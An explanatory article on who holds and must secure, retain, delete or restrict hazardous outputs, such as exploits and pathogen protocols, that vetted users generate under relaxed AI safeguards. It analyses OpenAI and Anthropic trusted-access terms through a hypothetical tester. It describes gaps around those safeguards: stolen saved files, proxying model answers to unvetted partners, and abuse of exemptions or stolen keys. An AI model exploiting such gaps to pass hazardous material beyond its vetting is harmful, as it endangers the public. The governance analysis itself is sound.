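# Custody and sharing of hazardous outputs from AI models with relaxed safeguards

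## What vetted users generate and who ends up holding it

The custody of hazardous AI outputs is an AI governance question about who must look after dangerous material that people generate with an AI developer's permission. Developers of the most capable models block requests that could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. They lift some of those blocks for professionals who need such answers for their work, mainly security testers and biologists. These users can obtain code that breaks into a system, a laboratory protocol for work on a pathogen, or a route for making a toxic chemical. The developer can withdraw their access later, but they keep the files they saved, and by then several other organisations may hold copies.

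### What an exemption changes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blocks much of this material with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier detects a request in a protected area of biology, the system passes the request to a less capable model. A safeguard exemption is permission for a named user or organisation to use a model with some of these blocks reduced or removed. Developers grant exemptions through trusted-access programmes, in which they check applicants' identities and intended uses. Vetted users are applicants who pass these checks, as well as a developer's own staff when they work under an exemption.

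Vetted users can get the same underlying model as the public, with different safeguards. This is the case for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is restricted to vetted organisations, and Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company's safety policy requires other controls to compensate for relaxed safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response procedures as possible controls. Some blocks still apply to vetted users. OpenAI gives selected institutions more detailed answers on biology that has both beneficial and harmful uses, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* still rules out answers associated with weaponisation.

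Security testers ask for exemptions because their job is to break into systems with the owner's consent, and they need exploits to do it. An exploit is code that uses a software vulnerability, and a proof of concept is a minimal exploit that shows the flaw is real. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how GPT‑5.5 responded, with and without the exemption, to a request for a proof of concept against a published flaw in a common web framework. Under standard safeguards, the system either flagged the chat or offered defensive help instead, such as a tool that checks which version a server is running. Under the exemption, the model wrote the exploit, built a vulnerable server to try it on and documented both in a readme file. A more permissive version, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, then broke into a test service, using a workflow that saves whatever it captures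 to a file.

Biologists have a similar complaint. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic conceded that professionals could not yet use Fable for biology research or drug development. Such work can involve dangerous material. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. The pharmaphorum article *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers after Fable 5's launch, when it emerged that the system rerouted questions on chemical as well as biological research.

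Both companies have since widened access. Anthropic opened a verification programme for life scientists, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations worldwide could apply for the company's specialised biology model from September 2026. More vetted users means more saved files, and vetting is imperfect. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

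A hazardous output is model-generated material that could help cause serious harm if it reached the wrong person. Exploit code is the most immediate kind because a computer can run it as is. Pathogen-relevant protocols describe how to work with a dangerous organism in a laboratory, and pathogen-relevant sequences give part of its genetic code. A chemical synthesis route lists the steps for making a toxic compound from available ingredients. The raw output, meaning the response before a person has reviewed or edited it, may include material missing from the finished document, such as discarded attempts, alternatives, and details that an editor would have cut.

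### Where one exploit comes to rest

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group hires a small security firm to test its appointments website and signs an authorisation for the work. Dana, a tester at the firm, notices that the site runs on an outdated component with a known flaw. Her firm has a safeguard exemption and uses an AI model through a cloud provider. She asks the model for a proof-of-concept exploit, and the code it writes works against a copy of the site. She describes the result in her report and attaches the code as an appendix. The hospital's technicians then update the component, but by that time the exploit may be stored in five places.

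| Where the copy sits | Who holds it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of prompts and responses | The AI developer | The end of the retention period |
| Cloud systems that carried the request | The cloud provider | The provider's storage settings and contract |
| Dana's laptop and its backups | Dana and her firm | Deletion on the laptop and in each backup |
| The firm's code repository | The firm, and every colleague who has downloaded the project | Removal from the project's history and from each download |
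| The report on the test | The hospital, and anyone to whom it forwards the report | Deletion by each recipient |

The entry in the log is the developer's copy, and how long it lasts depends on the customer's terms. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires data retention for everyone enrolled, so that the company can watch for misuse, except for organisations that are already exempt. Some of those have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, so the first row of the table would be empty for them. The cloud provider's role also varies. On one of Google's platforms, for instance, the customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic before the programme will work, so both companies handle the same exchange.

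The file Dana saved is the user's copy, and it gets duplicated more easily. Repository software is designed to keep earlier versions of a project, so if she deletes the exploit from the current version, anyone with the project's history can still recover it. Her laptop's automatic backup may also have copied the exploit and the test's output file, which could contain the hospital's own data.

Sending the report to the hospital is onward sharing, which means passing an output from the vetted user to anyone else by private transfer, sale or publication. Developers have begun to regulate this step. Anthropic's security programme, for example, limits what raw output a client may see. The chain can also be longer than Dana's. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner scheme in which security vendors build OpenAI's relaxed model into the products and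 services they provide to their customers. Someone at the end of such a chain may receive the results without ever dealing with the developer.

Suppose the developer discovers that somebody used Dana's account to probe a system outside the authorised test, and it cancels the firm's exemption. The firm's next request is subject to the ordinary safeguards, but all five copies remain. The powers that developers reserve for this situation mainly affect the account. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access to its programme, and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* provides for suspension, termination and extra conditions on continued use. A developer could make deletion one of those conditions, but a user who has already lost access has little reason to comply, so the developer would have to rely on whatever a court would enforce.

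### Four duties that pull against each other

Custody means holding a copy together with responsibility for it. The five holders in Dana's case all have the exploit, or had it, and it does not follow that each of them has custody in this sense. Responsibility could take the form of four duties:

- to secure the copy, so that outsiders and unauthorised colleagues cannot get at it;
- to retain it for a set period;
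- to delete it, including backups, at a set point;
- to restrict it, by limiting who may receive it and in what form.

A holder can owe several of these duties at once, and they conflict, most clearly over retention. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off users who had disguised both their location and the purpose of their work. Any one of their biology requests could have looked legitimate, but a pattern gave them away, and somebody has to keep the requests to find a pattern. More generally, Carter and Butchello argue in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that controlled access provides a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool, as well as keeping some people out.

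The developer's log of exempted traffic is also worth stealing, because it could give a thief the recent work of every firm in the programme, while Dana's laptop holds only one tester's exploits. Deleting records sooner leaves less to steal but also less to investigate. Anthropic plans to let customers hold the records in their own cloud storage while automated monitoring runs on them there. This would break up the central store, but it would leave evidence of possible misuse with the organisation under scrutiny.

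Deletion also has drawbacks. Suppose Dana deletes the exploit as soon as the hospital has paid, and six months later an attacker uses similar code on another hospital. Her firm cannot show that its version was different, and the police have nothing to compare with the attacker's code. The firm could have kept a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from the file, which would show whether another file was identical. But the fingerprint would not match if the attacker had changed a single character. The hospital's technicians may also want to run the original exploit again after the next software update to check that the flaw has not come back, and they could not do that with a fingerprint.

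Finally, restricting access to a hazardous file can keep it from people who would use it to protect others. OpenAI describes defence as a relay in which researchers disclose a vulnerability along with a proof of concept and advice on the fix, monitoring companies learn to recognise attacks, and network providers put up temporary barriers. If Dana had found a new flaw, the software's maintainer would probably want her code to reproduce the problem. Each extra recipient speeds up the defence but adds another place the code could leak from.

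### Hazards with and without a patch

The right way to resolve these conflicts depends partly on whether anyone can repair the weakness that the output exploits. Software weaknesses can usually be repaired. Once the maintainer issues a patch, the exploit works only on machines whose owners haven't installed it. Firewall rules and configuration changes can weaken likely attacks before the patch reaches everyone.

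Exploit code loses its value gradually, though. The maintainers of the web framework in OpenAI's demonstration published their notice of the flaw on 3 December 2025. In May 2026, with patched versions available, GPT‑5.5 under standard safeguards still declined to write the exploit. OpenAI evidently still regarded the code as hazardous, presumably because some servers had not been updated. Even so, security researchers can plan for this decline. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the maintainer privately and publish only after a fix or a deadline, so the restriction on their exploit has an end date.

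Most biological and chemical information has no comparable fix. A vaccine comes closest to a patch, but it takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update, and many pathogens have no vaccine. Antidotes can treat some poisonings after they occur. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders, and governments can control the sale of chemical ingredients. These measures make a dangerous protocol harder to use, but the protocol remains accurate, so it may never become safe to share.

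Biological and chemical files are harder to use. Using them takes materials, equipment and skill, and experts are unsure how far a document alone would take someone. In its 2025 report, Anthropic assumed that a person with basic scientific training would need dozens of exchanges with a model over weeks or months to make a weapon, so it analysed seven ways an attacker might get sustained help. One was to abuse an exemption, either by passing the vetting or by stealing an approved customer's digital key. None of the seven involved stealing answers that an approved customer had already saved. That omission makes sense if an attacker needs sustained help, since a stolen file cannot answer follow-up questions. But Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker might obtain a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help from the model, in which case a saved plan would be dangerous by itself.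 Skilled adversaries also need less guidance, and Anthropic warned in 2026 that advanced models could speed up states' weapons programmes.

An exploit is ready to use but loses its value, while a pathogen protocol or a synthesis route takes skill to use and may keep its value indefinitely. Under a single rule, some files would probably be deleted too early and others released too soon. Each kind of output therefore needs its own terms for who owes which of the four duties, over which copies, and for how long. Those terms may come from developers' contracts, the customs of security research, the law on transfers, or the rules that biologists and governments drew up for publishing dangerous research. Many of these rules are older than the models, and it is unclear whether they cover an unpublished file that a model wrote on request.

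## OpenAI's trusted-access contracts for cybersecurity and biology

Vetted cybersecurity customers accept an addendum to OpenAI's standard business contract. In August 2026 the programme was called Trusted Access for Cyber, and its addendum had six clauses plus extra terms for government users. These terms specify in some detail who may use the model and for what purpose, but none covers storing, retaining, deleting or sharing what the model produces. Customers have to work out the rules for a saved exploit from the standard contract and OpenAI's general policies.

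### The cybersecurity addendum of August 2026

Under clause 1, customers guarantee that their application is accurate and promise to report any material change. Clause 2 restricts them to "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", such as security testing and vulnerability research, and lets them extend the exemption only to their own personnel.

Clause 3 defines the cyber abuse that OpenAI prohibits. The definition includes unauthorised access, data theft, exploitation, malware and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. Security testers handle exploitation and malware every day, so OpenAI exempts legitimate work. Customers may do research, authorised testing, malware analysis and "responsible disclosure", as long as the activity does not enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or "provide actionable assistance for abuse".

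Clause 4 covers credentials, meaning the organisation's ID, the accounts of approved staff and the API keys that let the customer's software reach the model. Only personnel with a valid need may use them, and the customer is responsible for all activity on them. The customer may not give the credentials to third parties, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell access to the capabilities behind them. That wording would apply to a firm that kept its credentials private but let outsiders send requests through its website. It does not clearly apply to a firm that sells a finished exploit, because the buyer cannot use the model to produce another.

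The customer must also notify OpenAI immediately, but only if it suspects misuse of the credentials or of the programme. If a thief copies exploits from a tester's laptop without using the account, the addendum does not require the customer to tell OpenAI.

Clause 5 gives OpenAI the same wide discretion to suspend or restrict access that it has in its biology programme. Clause 6, an indemnity, requires a customer to reimburse OpenAI if the customer uses the credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party makes OpenAI pay for the consequences. It also lifts the limits on the customer's liability in the standard contract, the OpenAI Services Agreement.

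The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap excluded indemnities. Because indemnities were already uncapped, the addendum's removal of the limits matters most for OpenAI's own losses. A firm that pays $20,000 a year would ordinarily owe OpenAI no more than that for a careless breach of contract, but under the addendum it could owe far more.

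The addendum's indemnity also requires that someone misused the credentials. Suppose Dana, the tester in the hypothetical hospital case, generates an exploit within the rules, and a thief takes it from her laptop and uses it on a clinic. Nobody has misused her account, so clause 6 does not apply. The Services Agreement has a broader indemnity for legal claims related to the customer's content, which includes outputs. If the clinic sued OpenAI, Dana's firm would probably have to cover the cost. The firm therefore has a financial reason to protect its files, although the clinic gets no rights under the contract.

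Under further terms, approved government users may work only on an approved government mission, a government environment or infrastructure whose protection the government has validated, and they may not conduct offensive operations. Contractors may use the programme to support the approved work, but not for their general corporate security or to develop commercial products. The version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for US government buyers likewise bars them from sharing credentials and reselling access (OpenAI, 2026). These terms do not settle whether a contractor may reuse an exploit that it generated for a ministry once the job is over.

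### Daybreak and the internal-use rule

OpenAI has since made the programme part of Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products, and by November 2026 it had renamed the application form to match. Daybreak has two levels of access. Individuals can apply for the lower level, Blue, which is for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. The higher level, Red, is for businesses that carry out advanced security assessments, and some Red models need separate approval.

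Higher levels bring stricter controls on access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires organisations with Red to use single sign-on, a central login that the employer manages. By default, software can reach the GPT‑6 Cyber model only from approved internet addresses. The guide also suggests that new customers run a test by asking the model to write and document a proof of concept for a published vulnerability. A customer who does this may have a working exploit on file from the first day. OpenAI explains what to do if the model refuses, but not where to keep the exploit or when to delete it.

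The November rules limit Daybreak to internal use, as OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* already did in June. OpenAI now specifies that "internal" excludes "externally offered security services", which could be a problem for Dana's firm because it sells testing to outside clients. Daybreak permits testing on someone else's system with explicit authorisation, which the hospital has given her, but OpenAI seems to have meant to exclude services like her firm's. The hospital's own security staff would fit the rule much better.

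Firms that serve outside customers can apply to the partner scheme instead. OpenAI expects products that partners build on the model to give customers "curated outputs". When a partner's trained staff operate the model, customers "receive the outcome". Both phrases suggest that customers should get something more selective than the raw output, but OpenAI's public description of the programme doesn't define either one. Anthropic, by contrast, has an explicit rule on passing on raw output.

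### Ownership, policies and the end of the contract

The Services Agreement contains more about outputs. A revised version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive that tracks changes in companies' terms. The May 2025 text may still bind some customers, because OpenAI agreed not to apply later updates to order forms that both sides had already signed.

Customers own their outputs. OpenAI transfers to them any rights it might have, and ConductAtlas records the same rule in the 2026 version. Each customer is solely responsible for how it uses its outputs. OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar answers, which it does not treat as the first customer's property. Two security firms could therefore each own a nearly identical exploit, and one firm's careful storage would achieve little if the other published its copy online.

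Customers own their outputs but may not use them in a way that breaks the law or OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit developing weapons, including chemical and biological ones, as well as malicious or abusive cyber activity. These rules would forbid a biologist from giving a protocol to someone she knew was making a weapon, but they do not cover whether she could keep the protocol on an unencrypted drive.

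OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* is the policy that comes closest to regulating onward sharing. It asks users to review each output before sharing it, attribute it to themselves or their company, and make clear that AI generated it. They must not share anything that violates OpenAI's content policy or might offend people. The policy was probably written for entertainers more than penetration testers, since it includes advice on streaming and taking audience requests, but the Services Agreement makes it binding on business customers. A tester must therefore read an exploit before forwarding it, but may then send the whole raw output.

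The agreement's confidentiality clause treats the customer's content as confidential, so OpenAI may disclose it only as the contract allows, but customers remain free to disclose their own content. If one party passes the other's confidential information to a contractor, the contractor must accept duties at least as strict as those in the agreement. No similar requirement applies when a vetted user passes a hazardous output to someone else.

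When the contract ends, OpenAI deletes its copy of the customer's content within thirty days, and ConductAtlas reports that the 2026 version keeps this deadline. OpenAI may keep content that broke its rules, and may share information about it where necessary to protect others from harm. The customer has no matching duty to delete its own copy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do require customers to permanently delete, on termination, all copies of OpenAI software installed on their own machines. The Services Agreement also restricts the use of outputs to train competing AI models. OpenAI can evidently attach conditions to material that leaves its systems, and it has done so where its commercial interests are at stake.

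The May 2025 version has another gap: the clauses that continue to apply after termination include the customer's indemnity but not the restriction on using outputs. A former customer that published a dangerous exploit might therefore have to cover OpenAI's legal costs without having broken any surviving obligation about the exploit. OpenAI could still pursue breaches from before the contract ended.

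How long OpenAI keeps its copy during the contract depends on the customer's arrangements. Customers approved for Daybreak must request zero data retention separately if they want it. Projects with zero data retention generally need an additional arrangement, called Private Safety Processing, before they can access GPT‑6 Cyber.

### The biology addendum

OpenAI's biology addendum follows the same plan but relies more on the customer's institution. The June 2026 wording, still in force at the start of September, restricts customers to "institutionally authorized" research that they described in their application. A biologist with an approved account may not use it to start an unrelated project on her own initiative.

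Customers also make guarantees to OpenAI about how they run their organisations. They must have policies on misconduct and a way to report it, such as an anonymous channel. They must control insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it, through measures such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. A named person must oversee use of the programme and watch for insider threats. Customers must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access, misuse of the programme or a violation of the terms.

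These guarantees come closer to covering custody than anything in the cybersecurity addendum, because an insider is well placed to copy a protocol and take it elsewhere. But the reviews and the reporting duty concern access to the programme. An institute could check every month who can log in while keeping its saved protocols on a shared drive open to the whole department. If an outsider copied the drive, the institute could reasonably conclude that nobody had compromised its access to the model and that it had nothing to report.

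The biology addendum has an indemnity like the one for cybersecurity, but omits the sentence that lifts the limits on liability. This omission gives biology customers little protection against third parties' claims, because the May 2025 agreement already exempts indemnities from its liability cap. The cap still applies to most of what customers might owe OpenAI for its own losses.

### GPT-Rosalind and the special programmes

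OpenAI depends on its customers most with GPT‑Rosalind, its specialised biology model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for one version, says that the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and that trusted access is "the primary safeguard". The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's more widely available models have automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time, but the company does not run these on GPT‑Rosalind. It looks for misuse with classifiers and specialist reviewers and can then restrict or revoke access, though by that time the user may have saved the answer.

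The card's test results give some idea of how useful a saved answer might be. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory protocols they had used, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 answered 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for the general-purpose GPT‑5.5. On virology troubleshooting, GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 scored 51% and GPT‑5.5 scored 54%. OpenAI had not trained GPT‑Rosalind‑5.5 specifically in virology. A competent laboratory could get real help from such a model but would have to catch many mistakes. OpenAI placed the model in its High category for biological and chemical capability, below the Critical level.

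In *Request access*, the form for GPT‑Rosalind's research preview before the wider release, OpenAI asked for much the same governance as in the biology addendum. It also expected applicants to give access only to people with a defined need, remove it promptly when that need ended, and protect their systems against account theft. Participants accepted separate terms for the research beta. Under the May 2025 Services Agreement, beta products do not go through the same security measures and audits as finished ones, and OpenAI accepts no liability for them. Unless the separate terms provided otherwise, OpenAI gave early users of a model with few built-in refusals a weaker promise about the security of its copy of their outputs than it gave ordinary business customers.

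OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access to the finished product, Discovery for everyday scientific work under closer monitoring and Research for more advanced projects. Both cover internal work by authorised personnel. Users may not share credentials or open the model to outsiders through a customer-facing product, API, agent or service. Approval of one university laboratory does not extend to the rest of the university, so colleagues in other laboratories may count as outsiders. For large datasets, OpenAI recommends leaving the files in the laboratory's own storage and letting the model analyse them there. The results are likely to be stored there too, under the laboratory's existing security.

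Two smaller programmes also leave custody of outputs unspecified. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access through its Life Science Research Special Access Program, then relies on its *Usage Policies* and monitoring. Rosalind Biodefense gives sponsored access to developers of tools against biological threats. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which helps companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and plans to test the model in systems that write detailed threat assessments of genetic sequences. A screening company presumably has to show part of an assessment to the customer who placed the order, and that part could be hazardous if it explained too precisely what made a sequence dangerous. OpenAI's announcement does not specify who may receive these assessments.

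### Publishing an exploit, emailing a protocol

Suppose Dana now works for the hospital group itself, which has Daybreak access. She finds a new flaw in the appointments software and uses the model to write a working exploit. She reports the flaw privately. After the maintainer issues a patch, she wants to publish the exploit alongside a conference talk.

Her employer owns the exploit, so OpenAI has no claim to it as property. The August addendum lists responsible disclosure among the permitted activities, which should cover her private report. It is less certain to cover publication, because some hospitals will not have installed the patch and a working exploit is actionable assistance in the ordinary sense of the words. If OpenAI applied the condition on actionable assistance strictly, customers could hardly ever publish an exploit. But publication after a fix is usually the last step of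 coordinated disclosure, so it would be odd to permit responsible disclosure and forbid publication.

OpenAI's help pages, in both June and November, defined cyber abuse more narrowly, as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of a system, including through dual-use activity that is malicious or exceeds its authorisation. Dana's talk would not compromise any system. But OpenAI also forbids using its services to "facilitate" abuse, and the talk might do that if someone in the audience used it to attack a hospital with unpatched systems the next day.

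Dana probably cannot publish a working exploit before a patch exists, but probably can once most users have installed it. The addendum does not say how many days she would have to wait after the patch is released. According to OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, the company has a policy for its own disclosures of vulnerabilities to third parties, but the addendum does not require customers to follow it. Dana would also have to review the code, put her name or her employer's on it, and label it as AI-generated. Since OpenAI can suspend the hospital's access at its sole discretion, it would be prudent to ask OpenAI first.

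A biologist at an institute with approved access might use the model to draft a protocol for a vaccine project, then want to email it to a project partner whose university lacks access. She was entitled to generate the protocol if the institute authorised the project and described it in the application. Emailing the protocol gives her partner neither a password nor a way to query the model, so the addendum's rules on programme access do not stop her, provided the transfer is lawful and she has no reason to think he is making a weapon. OpenAI leaves compliance with trade law to the customer.

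The partner then writes back with questions, and she puts each one to the model and forwards the answers. After a week, he has had much of the benefit of an approved account without being vetted. The Daybreak rules forbid this kind of "proxying", but they apply to cybersecurity. GPT‑Rosalind's rule covers opening the model to outsiders through a product or service, and a colleague who forwards answers is arguably providing neither. The partner has accepted no duties to OpenAI, so he can forward everything to his own students.

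### Should the customer's institution decide?

The best reason to leave these decisions to the institution is that it knows more than OpenAI does. The biologist's employer can find out who her partner is, what his laboratory can handle and whether the project needs the complete protocol. Many institutions already have staff who review hazardous experiments, some of them under government policy on dual-use research. OpenAI would see a request from an approved account and perhaps a short description of the project. If every transfer needed OpenAI's permission, scientists responding to an outbreak might wait days for an answer from a company with less expertise.

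A rule that applied only to outputs would also be hard to administer. Dana might take twenty lines from the model, rewrite half of them and add fifty of her own. OpenAI could insist that she delete the resulting code, but it would have trouble determining how much of it was still an output. She could have written an equally dangerous exploit without AI, and OpenAI would have had no control over what she did with it. Customers might reasonably object to letting a supplier control their research or inspect their computers to confirm deletion.

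But some vetted users, such as individuals with Daybreak Blue, have no institution and so no security department or research committee to consult. OpenAI's terms for individuals make users responsible for their content without giving them anyone to ask. Even a well-run institution may underinvest in security, because the victims of a leaked exploit are mostly other organisations. The indemnity corrects this only if a victim traces the attack to a particular file and brings a claim against OpenAI.

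OpenAI's reliance on trusted access strengthens the case for contractual terms. It gave up real-time blocking for GPT‑Rosalind because it trusted the organisation using the model. If that organisation emails an answer to someone else, OpenAI's vetting doesn't cover the recipient. OpenAI has the most leverage before it approves an application, when it can make access conditional on how the customer will look after the results.

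OpenAI could ask more of its customers without deciding what they publish or judging their scientific collaborations. It could extend the 24-hour notice to thefts of saved files. It could then alert the maintainer of the affected software or look for similar requests on other accounts. It could also require customers to store hazardous outputs under the same access controls they already apply to the model. Customers with good security would have little extra work. They would all still have to decide which files were hazardous enough to count, and a small security firm might find that harder than a research institute with a biosafety officer.

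## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and its limits on passing on model output

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, its trusted-access programme for security work, regulates what a security firm may pass to its clients, which OpenAI's cybersecurity addendum does not. An approved firm may give clients finished work that its staff have reviewed, but not the model's raw output. The rule applies only to work for customers, and it does not specify how the firm should store its own exploits or when to delete them.

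### What each tier leaves on disk

The programme had a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and sorting reported vulnerabilities and checking that they are real. Its users probably save more analyses than attack tools, though checking a vulnerability can require a working proof of concept. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, so its users routinely produce working attack code. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Exploits from this tier could do the most damage, and operators may be slow to patch equipment they cannot easily switch off.

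Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25, and only members of the team named in the application may join. Defense Access has no default cap, and on Anthropic's Team plan it extends to every user in the organisation. The caps don't limit how many colleagues can open an exploit after someone generates it.

The public gets less help than vetted users do from the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, general users can use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them, and the system redirects requests for exploits to Anthropic's Opus models. A thief who copied a vetted user's files might therefore get code that he couldn't have gotten from Fable himself.

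### Internal use, services and products

Every approved customer starts with permission for internal use, which is security work on its own code, products and infrastructure. Work for the customer's own clients is external use, and each service or product needs separate approval. Anthropic treats serving clients without that approval as a breach of the programme's terms and grounds for removal.

Most testing firms would apply to run a managed service, in which the firm's own staff operate the model. Clients never prompt it or see its raw output. They receive only finished deliverables, such as "a findings report or patched code", the examples Anthropic gave in October. The applicant must describe what clients will receive, and a company officer must sign off. Anthropic can therefore learn in advance whether a firm plans to send clients working exploits, but its public rules do not specify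 whether it would object.

A product is something a firm builds on the model for its customers to use, such as a vulnerability scanner. It is "constrained" if customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. In October, Anthropic was not reviewing applications for products. By December it was accepting them for constrained products, but only for defensive work under Defense Access and with data retention enabled. Approval remained unavailable for products that let customers prompt the model, so no vendor could use the programme to sell exploit-writing on demand.

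Constrained products make "raw output" harder to define. In a managed service, an employee reads the output before the client does. A scanner might send its results to the customer without anyone at the vendor reading them, so "raw" cannot simply mean "unreviewed", or every automated result would break the rule. The October guidance classed a product as unconstrained if customers could see the model's responses "as written", which may indicate what "raw" means. A scanner that reported only the location and severity of each flaw would presumably qualify as constrained, while one that displayed the model's full explanation would not. It is less clear whether a scanner would qualify if it copied a model-written proof of concept into a formatted report.

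Anthropic classes some work as internal use even when its outputs go to outsiders. This includes bug bounty research, in which companies pay people who report flaws in their software, and coordinated disclosure, provided the researcher works independently. An individual with Defense Access can therefore send a proof of concept to a company that has never dealt with Anthropic, and the public guidance does not require her to edit it first. If the same company hired a testing firm to look for the same flaw, the firm would need approval for a managed service and could not hand over raw output.

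The distinction depends on who commissioned the work, even though the exploit could be equally dangerous either way. One argument for it is that maintainers often need the code, and someone reporting a flaw on her own initiative is not reselling access to the model. Anthropic has also allowed more sharing in Project Glasswing, its controlled-access scheme for Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Independent researchers must stay "within the program's rules", which could mean the bounty scheme's disclosure rules or Anthropic's own.

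Internal research can also reach customers indirectly. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, the security company Secure.com says its researchers use the exemption to study attacks so that its automated product can detect and fix them more accurately. This research looks internal if customers receive only a better detection rule, but it would look much more like external use if the company put a model-written exploit in the product to test customers' systems.

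### A reviewed exploit in a client's report

Dana, the tester in the hypothetical hospital case, works for a small firm that tests other organisations' systems. Her firm would need Red Team Access to develop exploits, and then approval to offer its tests as a managed service. A small firm without a recognised accreditation must show, among other things, that at least two of its testers have offensive security certifications. It must also supply a client reference or a redacted document from recent work, such as a test report.

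Suppose the firm gets both approvals and Dana asks the model for a proof of concept against the hospital's appointments website. The model writes five versions, and two of them work. One retrieves patients' appointments, and the other makes the server display a harmless message. The model also describes a way around the hospital's firewall. Dana tries both working versions on a copy of the site. She chooses the harmless one, adds instructions for running it and attaches it to her report.

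The appendix probably complies with the rule. A findings report is one of Anthropic's examples of a deliverable, a member of staff has reviewed the code, and the hospital has not prompted the model. If Dana had found nothing to correct and had pasted in the model's code unchanged, she would still have complied, provided that review is enough to turn raw output into a finished deliverable. But if the rule bars clients from seeing unedited output, she would have had to change the code. Rewording a comment would have met that requirement without making anyone safer.

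Dana's review removed some of the hazard. She left out the version that takes patients' data and the route around the firewall, so someone who stole the report from the hospital would get less than someone who stole the files from her laptop. But she also made the exploit more dangerous in one way, because the report contains a single tested version with instructions. An unskilled attacker might well prefer that to the raw output, which would leave them to work out which of the five versions ran.

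Human review tends to improve an exploit if the reviewer checks it for accuracy, and to strip it down if the reviewer checks it for danger. Anthropic requires review but does not publish a standard for it.

Human review limits volume more reliably. Dana can check only so many reports a week, so a client could not use her firm to produce hundreds of exploits. She would also notice if the hospital asked her to attack a competitor's website, and could refuse. Denying clients direct access to the model may matter more than cleaning up what they receive, because they then can't ask it to adapt an exploit to a new target.

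Anthropic limits managed services to code and systems that the client owns or operates. The hospital operates its website, but the flaw is in a component that other organisations also use. An exploit from an authorised test of the hospital's site could work on all of those organisations' sites until they update the component.

Anthropic has little control over the report after the handover. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who submit inputs to its products, and the hospital has only read a document. The policy's penalties range from warnings to termination of access, and the hospital has no access to terminate. Dana's firm could forbid the hospital to forward the code, but it would have to do so through its own contract.

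Anthropic could go further and keep working exploits out of deliverables. The hospital mainly needs to know which component to update, and Dana could demonstrate the attack live and return to retest the site. But some clients dismiss a finding they can't reproduce, and others would have to pay for another visit for each retest. Under a narrower rule, Dana would deliver the exploit separately from the report, only to the technicians who will run it, with a deletion date. Managers and insurers could then read the report without receiving the code.

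### Security controls for logins and for files

Dana's firm keeps all five versions, the notes on the firewall and the finished report, whatever the client receives. To join the programme, the firm must attest that it has certain security controls. Most protect the firm's access to the model, and some also protect what it has saved.

| Control | Tiers | Effect on the account | Effect on a saved exploit |
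|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, a login that a fake website cannot easily capture | Red Team and Specialized; Defense from 15 December 2026 | Makes a stolen password insufficient | None, unless the file store uses the same login |
| Replacement of API keys at least every seven days | All | Limits how long a stolen key works | None |
| Company-domain accounts | Red Team and Specialized | Help the employer to cut off a tester who leaves | None; the tester may still have copies |
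| Organisation-controlled devices | Red Team and Specialized | Keep logins off personal computers | Let the employer secure the files, if they stay on those devices |
| Outbound network controls | Red Team and Specialized | Limit where a compromised computer can connect | Can block some attempts to send files out |
| Background checks | Red Team and Specialized | Reduce the risk of an untrustworthy user | Reduce the risk that an insider takes files |
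| Single sign-on | Specialized | Lets the employer manage logins centrally | None, unless the file store uses it too |
| Managed devices with malware protection | Specialized | Protect the computer on which the tester logs in | Can stop some malware from copying files |

The controls on devices, networks and staff would make it harder to steal files from Dana's laptop. But none of them requires the firm to encrypt its exploits, restrict who can open the code repository, record who has made copies or delete anything when a job ends. They also apply only to the firm, so the hospital can keep the report on any computer.

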